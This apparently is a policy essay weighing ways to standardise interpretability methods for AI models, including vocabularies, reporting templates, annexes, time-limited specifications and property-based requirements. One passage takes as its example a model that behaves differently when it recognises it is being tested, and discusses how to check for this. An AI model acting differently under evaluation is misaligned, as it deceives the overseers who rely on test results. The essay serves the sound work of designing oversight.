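| Instrument | What it fixes | What stays open | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of terms | Whether and how to measure | Definitions that embody a disputed theory |
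| Reporting template | Which details a report includes | The choice of measure and any threshold | Complete forms that describe weak evidence |
| Informative annex | One or more worked methods | Whether to use them | Auditors treating examples as requirements |
| Technical specification with a review date | A method, for a limited period | Later changes | Renewal without new evidence |
| Requirement for a property | What the developer must show | The method of showing it | Developers choosing the most flattering method |

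Standardising vocabulary is the least risky of these, and the confusion over "interpretability" shows that it is needed. But defining a feature as "a concept represented by a direction in activation space" would assume an answer to a question that researchers are still investigating. Drafters could instead define it neutrally, as the output of a specified procedure, and leave open whether that output matches a concept.

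A reporting template could build on model cards, which NIST regards as well studied. For a probe, it might include the model version, layer, tokens, training examples, random seeds, uncertainty and share of faulty cases in the test set. It could also include negative results and the result of the best output-based test of the same property. Without those last two items, readers of even a careful report might not learn that a simpler test works better.

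An informative annex lets a committee publish a complete example without obliging anyone to follow it. JRC's position on guidance implies that the annex wouldn't confer a presumption of conformity by itself. Customers and auditors could still create pressure to follow it by asking for whatever appears in the document. A note of a few lines stating what the method has failed to show would help.

A technical specification needs firmer evidence than an annex. ISO's rules call for review of one within three years, compared with five for a full international standard, but a committee can confirm the old text without revising it. Drafters could therefore make an internal measure lapse automatically on a set date unless a second laboratory had reproduced its results on current models.

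The European Commission's October 2026 proposal would allow interim outputs of standards work to support conformity, according to The Brussels Times. This could shorten delays, but it could also give legal weight to a method before the usual process had finished testing it. The proposal would also clarify the use of common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself when standards aren't ready. *Common Specifications*, a 2025 brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, warned of unresolved copyright questions and a risk of fragmentation if the Commission extended their use before the wider reform. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal.

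The last option is to name the property and leave the method open. This fits NIST's preference for performance-based standards, which specify an outcome but not how to achieve it. JRC similarly accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It wants standards to set criteria for choosing measures, and the technical conditions for measuring and reporting robustness.

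For example, a standard could require developers to show that a model's safety results don't depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. One developer might suppress test-related directions in the model's internal representations and repeat the evaluation. Another might compare the results with carefully protected records of real use. If a better method appeared, developers could adopt it without waiting for the standard to be revised.

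A developer who is free to choose the method could evade the requirement by trying five and reporting the one that found no problem. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 similarly lets developers set their own thresholds. To prevent this, the requirement would have to make developers choose the method and threshold before seeing the results, disclose every method they tried, and let an independent assessor run a different method. The assessor would need access to the model, which the same standard could require without specifying a probe, layer or score.
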